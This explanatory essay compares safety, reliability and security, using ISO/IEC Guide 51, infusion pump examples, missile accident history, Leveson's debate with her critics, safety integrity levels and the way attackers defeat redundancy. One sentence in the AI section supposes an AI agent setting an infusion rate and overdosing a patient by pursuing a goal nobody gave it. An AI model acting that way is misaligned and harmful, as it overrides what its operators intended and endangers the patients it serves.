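# Safety, security and reliability in engineering and AI: the distinctions and the cost of confusing them

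## What safety, reliability and security mean in engineering

Engineers want machines, plants and software to be safe, reliable and secure. A system is safe when it carries no intolerable risk of harm. It is reliable when it will probably do its specified job for as long as people need it, and secure when it withstands people who try to misuse or damage it. Each property has its own standards and measures, and often its own specialists. People use the three words interchangeably in ordinary speech, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often do too.

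An infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, illustrates how safety, reliability and security differ. Suppose a pump delivers exactly the rate on its screen, year after year, but its keypad lets a tired nurse enter 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5.0 without asking for confirmation. That pump is very reliable but dangerous. Another pump stops and sounds an alarm whenever a sensor gives a doubtful reading, which happens twice a shift. It is unreliable, but it is safe if a spare is nearby and the patient can go without the drug for a minute. If the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure, the same stoppage could kill, so safety depends on the ward as well as the pump. A third pump has dose limits, a confirmation step and a long record without breakdowns, but it accepts commands from any device on the hospital network. It is well protected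 against accidents but not secure, because an attacker on the network could use it to harm a patient.

### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a common starting point for the vocabulary. The two international standards bodies wrote it to advise the committees that write product standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society".

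The definition of safety therefore includes a social judgement. A rate of injury that hospitals once accepted may be intolerable now, even though the pump is the same, and ISO/IEC call for reviewing the tolerable level whenever new technology makes improvement affordable. They also warn that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which no product can guarantee. They advise drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where possible and to name the aim instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

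The definition also covers a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0. Designers have to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could readily have predicted. ISO/IEC rank design changes first, such as a keypad that cannot accept the absurd rate, then guards and protective devices, and information for the user last, because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions.

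Several steps separate a hazard from an injury. In *Railway Safety and Security*, Schnieder, Schnieder and Ständer (2017) arrange the terms of Guide 51 as a causal chain, using the example of a train that passes a red signal. Passing the signal is the hazardous event. Whether a collision follows depends, among other things, on whether the train enters the next section of track and whether another train is there. The probability of harm therefore also depends on how long the hazard lasts and how long people are exposed to it, so a designer cannot calculate it from the failure rate of signals or brakes alone.

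Many safety engineers use "hazard" only for the middle of this chain, a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside the system are unfavourable. Examples are a train that has passed a red signal and a pump running at ten times the prescribed rate. The narrower sense suits designers because they can control the pump but not the patient's health.

The simplest way to put a number on risk is to multiply the probability $p_i$ of each possible harm by its severity $s_i$ and add up the products:

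$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

This is the expected value of harm. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the field's vocabulary, traces the idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. A well-known problem with this measure is that it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death the same as a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths, though many people do not see them as equal. Guide 51's wording, a "combination" of probability and severity, leaves room to weigh catastrophes more heavily.

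### Reliability and failure

Reliability involves no notion of harm. It is the probability that something performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. If $T$ is the time until the first failure, then

$$R(t) = P(T > t)$$

is the probability of surviving to time $t$. When the failure rate is a constant $\lambda$, this becomes $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$. Take pumps that fail on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that one of them runs for 1,000 hours without failing is $e^{-0.1}$, about 90%. The chance that it reaches 10,000 hours is $e^{-1}$, about 37%, so nearly two pumps in three fail before the average lifetime is up. A constant rate is a fair description of many electronic parts in mid-life. It fits worn bearings badly, and software worse, since code does not wear out and its failures depend on which inputs arrive.

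The word "specified" matters because a component or system fails only when it stops doing what its specification requires. If the specification doesn't cover implausible rates, the pump that delivers 50 millilitres an hour has not failed, and the overdose is not counted in $R(t)$.

The meaning of "fault" is less settled than that of "failure". Schnieder and colleagues point out that one standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (the IEC in ISO/IEC Guide 51) defines a fault as the result of a failure, while another defines it as an abnormal condition that may cause one, so two engineers can each follow an IEC standard correctly and disagree about which comes first.

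### Security, vulnerability and threat

Computer security specialists usually divide their subject into three properties, which Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016) define for information systems in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter information or its processing. Availability means that people with permission can always access both. For the pump, confidentiality concerns who can read the patient's record, integrity concerns who can change the rate, and availability concerns whether the nurse can operate the controls when she needs them.

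All three depend on a policy, a statement of who may do what. If a pharmacist and a stranger send the pump the same command to raise its dose limit, only the stranger's command is a breach, because the policy allows only the pharmacist to change the limit. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to break the policy. For example, the third pump accepts commands from any device on the network. To decide which weaknesses matter, security engineers write a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. A thief who wants patient records and an insider who wants to harm one patient call for different defences, so a pump that is secure against the thief may still be open to the insider.

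Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević cite a broader definition of security, in which a secure system can "perform its mission or critical functions" despite threats. This brings security close to reliability under attack. The term "cybersecurity" has no agreed scope either. Bertholat and Merad (2025), in *Decoding CyberSecurity*, traced the term through 51,711 research publications and found that its associations shifted over time from critical infrastructure and homeland security towards governance, education and, more recently, machine learning. They argue that a narrow reading leads organisations to overlook human and organisational weaknesses, while a broad one can misdirect spending. Both effects are plausible, but their word count does not measure either.

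### Two ways of dividing safety from security

Engineers who want a sharp distinction between safety and security usually draw it in one of two ways. The first is to separate accidents from malice. In *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, Kriaa (2016) uses "safety" for risks of accidental origin and "security" for risks from malicious attacks, though she presents this as a convention for her own study rather than an absolute definition.

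The other distinction, between safety and security, depends on the direction of the harm. In *Safety Versus Security*, a paper for the nuclear industry, Clements and StJohn-Green credit the software engineer Barry Boehm with the formula that for safety, "the system must not harm the world", and for security, the world must not harm the system. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, similarly defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration.

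Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, bring both tests into a single scheme. Its name abbreviates the two contrasts, system against environment and malicious against accidental. Crossing them yields four kinds of case, here with the pump as the system:

| What happens | Accident or malice? | Which way does the harm travel? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse mistypes the rate and the patient gets an overdose | Accident: safety | Pump to patient: safety |
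| An intruder raises the rate and the patient gets an overdose | Malice: security | Pump to patient: safety |
| A burst pipe soaks the pump and ruins it | Accident: safety | Surroundings to pump: security |
| An intruder wipes the pump's software | Malice: security | Surroundings to pump: security |

The tests give the same answers for the first and last rows and contradictory answers for the middle two. Industries also use the terms differently. Engineers who run electricity grids call a grid secure when it can withstand the sudden loss of a line or a generator, often from a non-malicious cause such as lightning. In a nuclear plant, security means protection against theft and sabotage. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet mapped the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications onto their framework and found inconsistencies and overlaps among them.

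Both tests classify every case as either safety or security, but the working definitions of the two words allow a case to be both. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety in terms of harm, whatever the cause, so an overdose counts as harm whether it results from a slip of the finger or a murder. Security, understood as protection against people who act on purpose, depends on the cause. The intruder's overdose is therefore both a safety problem and a security problem. The soaked pump is only a safety problem, because nobody meant to soak it and Guide 51 counts damage to property as harm, even if no patient goes without the drug. This overlap is less tidy than a strict division, but it has a practical advantage, because neither the safety team nor the security team can hand the tampered pump to the other and consider the matter closed.

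### One word for two things

Many languages use the same word for safety and security, so distinguishing them takes extra words. Sarah Spiekermann, who studies information systems, lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. Clements and StJohn-Green add Danish and Russian, and describe a briefing on nuclear security for senior managers of nuclear facilities, most of whom had a background in safety. The slides were translated from English into Spanish, and nobody noticed until the rehearsal that "security" had become a word the audience could take to mean safety. They also imagine a worse case, in which a manager refuses to fund security because *seguridad* already has a budget.

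The rehearsal caught the mistake, and the paper raises the refused budget only as a possibility, without citing a case. A language with one noun for both safety and security can still distinguish them by adding a qualifier. German engineers say *funktionale Sicherheit* for the correct working of protective functions and *IT-Sicherheit* for protection against hackers. English has two nouns, but people still often confuse them.

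French also has two nouns, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, whose meanings vary by industry. Aviation safety is *sécurité aérienne* and nuclear safety is *sûreté nucléaire*, as the official European titles in the dictionary Multitran show. Outside the nuclear industry, *sûreté* commonly means protection against malicious acts. The English version of Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, part of a French engineering encyclopedia, defines "safety", except in "nuclear safety", as protection against terrorism and other malice, evidently because the translator used the nuclear meaning of *sûreté*.

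French nuclear usage only partly reverses the ordinary meanings of *sûreté* and *sécurité*. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossaire de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires de l'AIEA* (2024) uses *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security. Under the French statute *Loi n°2006-686 du 13 juin 2006* (2006), however, *sécurité nucléaire* includes *sûreté nucléaire*, radiation protection, the fight against malicious acts, and civil protection after an accident. A French official who speaks of *sécurité* in a nuclear plant may therefore mean the guards at the gate or the entire effort, including reactor design. Some French computing researchers, including Ruault and colleagues, also use *sûreté* for accidents and *sécurité* for malice. GAENA's *Sûreté et sécurité nucléaire* (2024), a briefing by retired staff of France's atomic energy commission, explains that the two words mean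 the same thing by etymology, but practice gave them different senses that vary with company culture.

### The same words in AI

The field of AI has adopted all three words, with competing definitions, and has added terms of its own. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out tasks over many steps. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. In security, red teaming means staging an attack to test an organisation's defences, while in AI it usually means probing a model for harmful outputs.

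If a hospital lets an AI agent set an infusion pump's rate, an overdose can result from a breakdown, a nurse's bad instruction carried out perfectly, or an intruder. It can also result from the agent pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, and it is not obvious whether that counts as an accident or as malice.

There are good reasons to treat safety and security as closely related. Schnieder and colleagues compared the causal chains of the two and found that they have the same structure. In *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering*, a review with 201 references, Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou (2013) found that each field had borrowed architectures, diagrams and ways of analysing risk from the other, though security had borrowed more. But the fields can share methods without sharing a name. Clements and StJohn-Green want the two disciplines to design systems together, yet they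 warn against letting safety absorb security, because either could lose the skills that make it useful.

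## How safety became separate from reliability

Safety became a separate engineering discipline, called system safety, in the United States Air Force during the race to build long-range nuclear missiles in the 1950s and 1960s. Reliability engineering was developing at the same time, because the armed forces were buying more and more electronics and much of it broke down. Reliability engineers counted failures and tried to reduce them. The founders of system safety had noticed that many accidents began in the design or in the way parts worked together.

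### The missile programmes

The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 lives between 1952 and 1966, according to Nancy Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). Investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots, but some engineers had long disagreed. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) quotes William Stieglitz, who argued in 1946 that "safety must be designed and built into airplanes", just like performance and stability. The usual practice, which engineers called fly-fix-fly, was to fly an aircraft, find out why it crashed, fix the cause and fly again.

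When early Atlas and Titan missiles blew up, there were no pilots to blame. The missiles burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which crews had to load just before launch because it boils away. Nobody on these projects was specifically responsible for safety. Each designer and manager was supposed to look after it in his own part of the work, so problems where one part met another often went unnoticed until too late. In July 1960 the Air Force opened a system safety office at its missile division, and in April 1962 it issued its first system-wide safety specification, BSD Exhibit 62-41. Contractors now had to search for hazards systematically and deal with them in an order of preference much like that of ISO/IEC Guide 51, with design changes first and special procedures last. That autumn the director of the Minuteman programme, which was building a solid-fuelled missile, made system safety a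 contract deliverable.

The best-known accidents of the period came after this specification. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos, though no one was hurt. Simpson (2006), in *LOX and RP-1*, a history written for former missile crews, dates the explosions from June 1963 to May 1964. All four happened during exercises in which a crew loaded the oxygen, raised the missile to the surface, simulated a launch, lowered the missile and drained it.

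In the February 1964 accident, a squadron commander ordered the "nonessential" electrical supply switched off after a crew noticed a leak. The switch worked, cutting power to the pumps that cooled the diesel generators, the main exhaust fan and the pump for the fire-fighting spray. A diesel overheated, leaked fuel caught fire, and the fire burned through wiring and opened an oxygen valve. A month later, another crew kept a vent closed because the silo already held too much oxygen. The vent also worked, opening by itself when pressure built up, and oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit hit the cables holding the launch platform. The cables broke and the loaded missile dropped three feet.

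Investigators suspected more ordinary causes for the other two explosions. They suspected contaminated oxygen or a broken bolt in one and a misaligned pipe coupling in the other, where a stuck valve also disabled the fire spray. The Atlas record shows that component failures mattered, but that they combined with design choices and crew decisions in ways that no designer of a single part had been responsible for foreseeing.

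Leveson writes that the necessary safety modifications were so expensive that the Air Force retired the weapon and sped up Minuteman. The dates cast doubt on this as a full explanation. Stumpf (2025), in the *Journal of the Air Force Historical Foundation*, reports that the Air Force announced the phase-out of Atlas and Titan I on 24 May 1963, a week before the first Atlas F explosion, and that the older missiles had become obsolete because Titan II and Minuteman could launch much faster. The accidents may have hastened the phase-out, which the 1963 plan allowed to run until 1968. Simpson reports that in the summer of 1964 the Air Force still expected to keep the Atlas F for some time, but then scheduled its removal by mid-1965.

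System safety spread anyway. The Department of Defense required it on all development contracts in 1966, and in 1969 issued MIL-STD-882, the standard that American military programmes have used, with revisions, ever since. Leveson dates it to June and the Air Force Safety Agency to July. The standard covered all the services and the whole life of a system, from first concept to disposal. A 1977 revision added categories of probability to the existing categories of severity, so that a manager could weigh a hazard and formally accept the remaining risk. The standard never put safety above everything else, and the handbook lists among its founding principles that safety competes with other disciplines and does not override them.

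It is hard to prove that system safety programmes prevented accidents, since nobody can count the crashes that did not happen. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours up to 1981. The F-14, which had such a programme, had 5.77. But the F-14 was a newer design from a different contractor, and the agency concedes that the comparison proves nothing. The agency's individual cases are more persuasive. One safety engineer found that a loss of voltage in a helicopter's radar circuit would result in a command to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. Two other aircraft types used the same system, and the Air Force kept all three off certain low-level missions until it had corrected the fault.

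### The silo elevator

Leveson describes an accident from a 1984 Air Force manual. The designers of a missile silo's counterweighted elevator had considered only how it would raise a fuelled missile to the surface for firing. In an exercise the missile isn't fired, so the elevator also had to lower it with its fuel on board. The first time a crew tried this, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. The explosion turned the 40-foot-wide silo into a hole about 100 feet across.

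She tells the story alongside the Atlas F explosions, but it fits an earlier accident better. According to Stumpf, a Titan I silo had an inner diameter of 40 feet. Strategic Air Command's *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988* records that a Titan I exploded in its silo at Vandenberg Air Force Base, California, on 3 December 1960, the first accident of its kind. According to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)*, the missile was fully loaded and the Air Force never repaired the site. If this was the elevator accident, it also happened early enough to have influenced the 1962 specification.

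Simpson, however, blames the Titan I accident on a braking unit that failed as the crew lowered the missile. That was a component failure only if the brake's specification included holding a fuelled missile on the way down. The Air Force manual's account suggests that it did not, in which case the accident began in the requirements, which should have included the ability to lower a fuelled missile as well as raise it.

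### What a reliability figure counts

Suppose a reliability engineer had studied that elevator before the accident. The usual first step is to list the parts and ask which of them the machine needs. If it needs all of them, engineers say that the parts are in series, as in a chain that breaks when any link does. If the parts also fail independently of one another, the probability that the machine works is the product of the probabilities that each part works:

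$$R_{\text{system}} = R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n$$

With 1,000 parts, each 0.9999 reliable, this gives

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$$

If a machine needs all of its 1,000 parts to work, and each part fails independently once in 10,000 uses, the machine fails almost once in ten uses. With 10,000 such parts, it would work only 37% of the time. Builders of complicated electronics learned from this arithmetic that parts which looked excellent individually could make a poor machine.

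The engineer can improve the figure in two ways. Parts that are 0.99999 reliable raise the elevator to about 0.990. Alternatively, a complete duplicate can stand by, so that the job fails only if both machines fail:

$$1 - (1 - 0.905)^2 \approx 0.991$$

Duplication works only to the extent that the two machines are independent. If they share a power supply, one fault can stop both. But duplication saves lives where it applies. In another accident from the 1984 manual, a single fault in a hydraulic system dropped a 120-ton silo door and killed five people. A backup is the standard defence against such faults.

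None of these figures would have revealed the danger of lowering a fuelled missile. Like the infusion pump's overdose, the missile's fall is outside the reliability calculation, because the elevator's specified function was to lift. From a figure of 0.905, the Air Force could have estimated how often the elevator would bring a missile to the surface. Even if every $R_i$ were 1, making the product 1, the missile could still fall while being lowered. Flight statistics also omit this danger. Stumpf calculates a flight reliability of 72% for Titan I, from 48 full successes in 67 launches, but this excludes missiles that explode while a crew is putting them away, because they were never launched.

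The engineers could have added lowering to the specification and calculated its reliability only after someone noticed it was missing, and by then a stronger brake would have been more useful than a probability. Reliability analysis usually runs from the bottom up, starting with a part and working out what happens if it fails. Hazard analysis starts at the top, with an event such as "a fuelled missile falls", and works back through everything that could cause it, including parts doing their jobs at the wrong time. An analyst who listed the occasions on which a fuelled missile hangs from the elevator would probably have included lowering it. This is easy to say in hindsight, and hazard analysis can miss things too, but it at least makes analysts consider how the missile could fall.

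### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson later summarized the argument in a sentence that safety engineers still quote and dispute: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Sherwood's *Relationship of reliability and safety* (2018) started a debate about it on a mailing list for safety engineers.

Leveson's example of reliability without safety is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low while the reaction heated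 up. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents went into the atmosphere. In Leveson's analysis, no component failed, and the rule was sensible for most faults at most moments. She points out that if the engineers had foreseen the sequence, they would have made the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve, without needing to estimate how likely the sequence was.

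A system can also be safe without being reliable. Ladkin (2016), in *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, imagines two programs. One does its job 99 times in 100 but kills 20 people on the hundredth run. The other does its job only 80 times in 100 but never harms anyone when it fails. The first program is more reliable, but it kills an average of 0.2 people per run. Morgan (2018), in *New paper on MISRA C*, gives the more familiar example of an airliner that will not power up and sits on the tarmac, which is unreliable yet safe.

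As with the infusion pump that kept stopping, whether a failure is safe depends on the setting. The same airliner would not be safe if it lost power at 10,000 metres. A system can be safe without being highly reliable only if it has a safe state to fall back on. Comparing industries, Leveson notes that a nuclear plant can usually shut down in an emergency, while an aircraft in flight often cannot shut down the system that is causing trouble.

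Sometimes greater reliability makes a system more dangerous. In Leveson's example, raising the ratio of a pressure tank's burst pressure to its normal working pressure makes a rupture less likely. But it often brings new dangers of an explosion or chemical reaction if the tank does rupture, for instance because a stronger tank can hold more pressure before it bursts. Whether the change is worth making depends on both effects. If the stronger tank ruptures a tenth as often but each rupture kills 20 people instead of one, the expected number of deaths doubles.

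Stumpf describes a change to the Titan II missile in the 1970s that went wrong in a similar way, though it made the missile less accurate and killed no one. The missile's new guidance unit had a rotating platform, which in its original use turned once a minute. At that speed it broke down too often for a missile that would stand on alert for months, so engineers slowed it to one turn every four minutes. The software corrected the instruments' errors once per turn, so the errors now grew for four minutes between corrections. In a test flight in June 1976, the re-entry vehicle landed about one and a half nautical miles beyond its target. The slower platform was more reliable, and the software still worked as programmed.

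Leveson then developed STPA, a hazard analysis method for identifying unsafe control actions rather than failures. She later argued that it could also be used for security.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Two of the industries most admired for their safety instead based it largely on the reliability of components. In civil aviation, according to Leveson, engineers identify an aircraft's hazards, trace each one to the components that could cause it, and give every component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's required failure rate. They reach these targets by using high-quality parts, duplicating parts, and applying fixes learned from earlier accidents.

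Nuclear engineers rely on several barriers in a row. For radiation to escape, something must disturb the reactor, the protection system must fail to respond, and the physical barriers must give way. Suppose a dangerous disturbance comes once in ten years, the protection fails once in 1,000 times and the barriers once in 100. Then a release should happen about once in a million years:

$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.000001 \text{ per year}$$

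Engineers have traditionally justified multiplying the layers' failure probabilities by basing each layer on a different physical principle, so that one cause is unlikely to defeat two layers. Software weakens this justification because the same program, or the same mistaken assumption, can appear in more than one layer. Leveson says this worry slowed the adoption of computers in nuclear plants.

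She says both industries have succeeded partly because their designs change slowly. When this year's aircraft closely resembles last year's, the accident record is a good guide to what can go wrong, because most of the hazards that nobody foresaw at the start have already caused accidents. Strict regulation also helps. She adds that accident rates rose on aircraft with new technology such as computerised flight controls and display screens, as pilots began to make different kinds of mistake, but she gives no figures.

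Experience also protects only those who pass it on and act on it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the utility's president said poor feedback from earlier experience was one of the things that had left the plant vulnerable. Experience is also little help in judging the risk of a step that has not yet gone wrong. Before a Titan IV rocket launch in 1999, the risk analysts considered only problems from previous launches, so they rated the generation of a software constant as low risk because it had never caused trouble. That step was a critical factor in the loss of the mission, which put an $800 million satellite into a useless orbit.

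### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build protective equipment have a way of using reliability figures that avoids much of Leveson's criticism. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety equipment across many industries, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each states how rarely a protective function may fail when something calls on it. For functions that are seldom needed, such as an emergency shut-off, the levels are:

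| Level | Probability of failure on demand | At most one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 demands |

Functions that work continuously have limits per hour instead. SIL 4 then allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

The number comes at the end of an argument about hazards. Say that a reactor would overheat dangerously once in ten years if nothing intervened, and that its owners and regulators will tolerate an accident once in 50,000 years. The frequency of accidents is the frequency of demands on the shut-off multiplied by the probability that it fails:

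$$\frac{1}{50{,}000} = \frac{1}{10} \times p, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.0002$$

The shut-off must therefore meet SIL 3. Reliability is the right measure because the shut-off's only purpose is safety. Morgan gives the example of a light curtain, a row of beams in front of a machine that cuts the power when a worker's arm breaks one of them. If the power stays on, the worker may die, so for this function, being unreliable makes the system unsafe.

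A shut-off that responds to temperature also works regardless of why the reactor is overheating, an advantage that Leveson's examples tend to hide. Such a device, separate from the control computer, might have stopped the English reactor in time, even though nobody had foreseen a gearbox alarm just after the catalyst was added. Assigning a SIL to the control computer would not have helped, because even at SIL 4 it would have reliably frozen the controls.

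A SIL is still limited by the hazard analysis behind it, since no level applies to a protective function that nobody thought to install. It is also harder to interpret for software than for a relay or a valve, and demonstrating very low failure rates takes an enormous amount of testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 accepts statistical estimates of software failure, while DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, rejects them. It argues that software defects differ from random hardware failures and need different treatment.

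### Objections to the thesis

The mailing-list debate began with Sherwood's claim, stronger than Leveson's, that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Leveson teaches, and elsewhere had debunked the idea that system safety is correlated with component reliability. Ladkin (2018), in *New paper on MISRA C*, agreed with Leveson that many people still mistake one property for the other. But he called Sherwood's version somewhat misleading, because protective functions are components, IEC 61508 ties safety to their reliability, and more and more engineers have to comply with that standard or others derived from it. Leveson dislikes the thinking behind IEC 61508, and Ladkin recalls that she once called it "dangerous".

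When Sherwood quoted Leveson's actual sentence, Winter (2018), in *Relationship of reliability and safety*, questioned whether anything so general could mean much. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that reliability is necessary for safety in every system, and another, such as the light curtain, refutes the claim that it is never necessary. Leveson's sentence is correct if read as a warning against inferring safety from reliability alone, and the English reactor is enough to prove it. But this doesn't show that reliability is a poor guide to safety in practice, and Leveson herself wrote in 2003 that the two obviously overlap.

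Measuring the overlap would require data. Jones (2018), in *New paper on MISRA C*, accepted that the overlap varies from system to system, but asked how it is distributed across many systems and how strong a connection people in a given industry should expect. He thought the data might be hard to get, and the debate produced none.

Mostia, an engineer who works on plant safety systems, expects reliability and safety to be strongly connected in chemical plants. In *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety*, he replies to Leveson's formula "Reliability ≠ Safety" that "the more reliable a facility is, the safer it is." His best argument is that when ordinary equipment such as pumps and valves breaks down less often, it places fewer demands on the protective systems, which then have fewer chances to fail when needed. In the example above, if better equipment made dangerous overheating ten times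 rarer, the owners could meet the same target with a SIL 2 shut-off instead of SIL 3. People also have less reason to go near machinery that seldom needs repair.

Mostia also describes how safety and reliability can conflict. A plant may have two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown. If each misses one real emergency in 100, and they fail independently, both will miss only one in 10,000. But each also raises false alarms, so adding the second sensor roughly doubles the number of unnecessary shutdowns. The operators will call that system unreliable, though Mostia blames poor design for many such cases. His general rule holds for accidents that begin with a breakdown, which may well be most accidents in a chemical plant. It would not have helped at the English reactor, where better equipment would have carried out the same bad instruction.

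## How security differs from safety, and where the two conflict

Computer security grew out of the protection of secrets. The American military had traditionally kept computers that held classified files in isolated, guarded rooms. Time-sharing made this inadequate because it let many people use one machine at once from distant terminals, including some without clearance for the files on it. In 1967 the Department of Defense formed a task force on the problem, chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Its members came from the National Security Agency, the CIA, universities and computer companies. They finished the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) less than a year after the department issued its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882.

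The task force distinguished accidental disclosure, in which a fault or an operator's slip exposes a file, from deliberate penetration. It expected one set of controls to deal with both, and it asked for research on predicting failure probabilities, much as a reliability engineer would. But it saw that the two could be hard to tell apart, because an attacker might learn to cause software malfunctions and hide the attack among genuine ones. It concluded that existing technology could protect a system whose users all had clearance and worked at guarded terminals, but not one open to outsiders. Ware (2000), in a note on *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, recalled that the report stayed classified for nine years and launched computer security within the department.

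James Anderson, a consultant who had served on the task force's technical panel, then led a study for the Air Force. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) centers on the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the machine. Anderson argued that manufacturers had assumed a benign environment, so "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors". He saw little chance of adding security to a finished system.

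Anderson also doubted that testing could show a system to be secure. "Tiger teams", hired to break into computers, had so far succeeded every time. If one failed, he wrote, the system's security would be unknown, since a better team might still get in. A reliability engineer can learn more from a test without failures. If a pump runs for 10,000 hours without stopping, that is evidence about the next 1,000, because pumps fail from causes such as bearing wear, not because an attacker is looking for weaknesses.

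Safety and security follow different rules. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, write that British law requires operators to reduce safety risks "as low as reasonably practicable". For cybersecurity, operators of essential services must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which depend largely on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. Security law also puts more weight on detection, because a break-in can continue unnoticed for months while an accident is usually obvious. *An Example for Safety and Security* explains that in industrial plants, engineers following safety standards start by identifying hazards and adding functions that control them, while those following cybersecurity standards start by dividing the plant into zones and protecting the channels between them.

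### Why an attacker breaks the arithmetic

Suppose that a plant has two controllers, either of which can shut it down in an emergency, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands. The probability that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If the controllers fail independently, this is also 0.001, and they fail together once in a million demands.

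Independent failures are hard to achieve even without attackers. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report that when separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions tended to fail on the same inputs. Pairs of versions were still much more reliable on average than single ones, but less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

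An attacker with one exploit that works on both controllers removes the benefit altogether. Let $q$ be the probability that, when an emergency comes, someone has already disabled the pair. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q + (1-q) \times 0.000001$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, the pair fails about 100 times as often as the accident calculation predicts. Adding a third identical controller would reduce the accidental part of the failure probability to one in a billion but would not change $q$.

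The attacker can also choose when the emergency happens. The calculation behind a safety integrity level treats emergencies and shut-off failures as independent, but an attacker can disable the shut-off and then overheat the reactor. Clements and StJohn-Green give the example of redundant pumps that all stop at once, which a safety analyst would normally dismiss as too improbable. They add that an attacker could change the settings of a protective system so that it spreads an accident instead of containing it. Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, concludes that analysts cannot assume that failures are independent or random where there is a credible threat of attack. Shared software makes the problem worse. Johnson (2015), in *Why We Cannot (Yet) Ensure the Cyber-Security of Safety-Critical Systems*, points out that aviation, shipping, railways and power stations have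 all adopted off-the-shelf products such as Linux, so they share weaknesses and more people know how to exploit them.

Redundancy can still help against attackers if the copies have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer of defence strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. In principle, this could protect better than layers that fail independently, because no single attack would get through two layers with no weakness in common.

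The attacker's goal also matters. If a hospital keeps a patient's record on three servers, and an intruder has an independent 1% chance a year of breaking into each, the chance that intruders reach all three and destroy every copy is one in a million. But the chance that they read at least one copy is $1 - 0.99^3$, or almost 3%. The extra servers therefore protect the record's availability but nearly triple the risk to its confidentiality. One remedy is secret sharing, which splits the data so that an intruder who breaks into a few servers learns little.

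### Estimating the chance of an attack

The controller example uses an invented value of $q$, and engineers disagree about whether anyone could find a better one. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter on international standards, argues that probability does not belong in security, and that the usual definition of risk, which relies on probability, does not belong there either.

Littlewood and Strigini argue instead that probability can be applied to attacks. They recall that people once denied it could be applied to software failures, because a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time. But nobody could say when that input would arrive, so users still couldn't predict the failures. Likewise, although an attack is deliberate, the system's owner doesn't know when the next one will succeed. The probability expresses the strength of the owner's belief, which need not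 come from counting past cases.

This defends the concept well but doesn't supply the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini accept that vandalism by large crowds leaves enough data for a forecast, while a single attack by a hostile government leaves almost none. They see more value in comparing designs. In the controller example, an engineer can tell without estimating $q$ that a third identical unit is a poor defence against a shared exploit.

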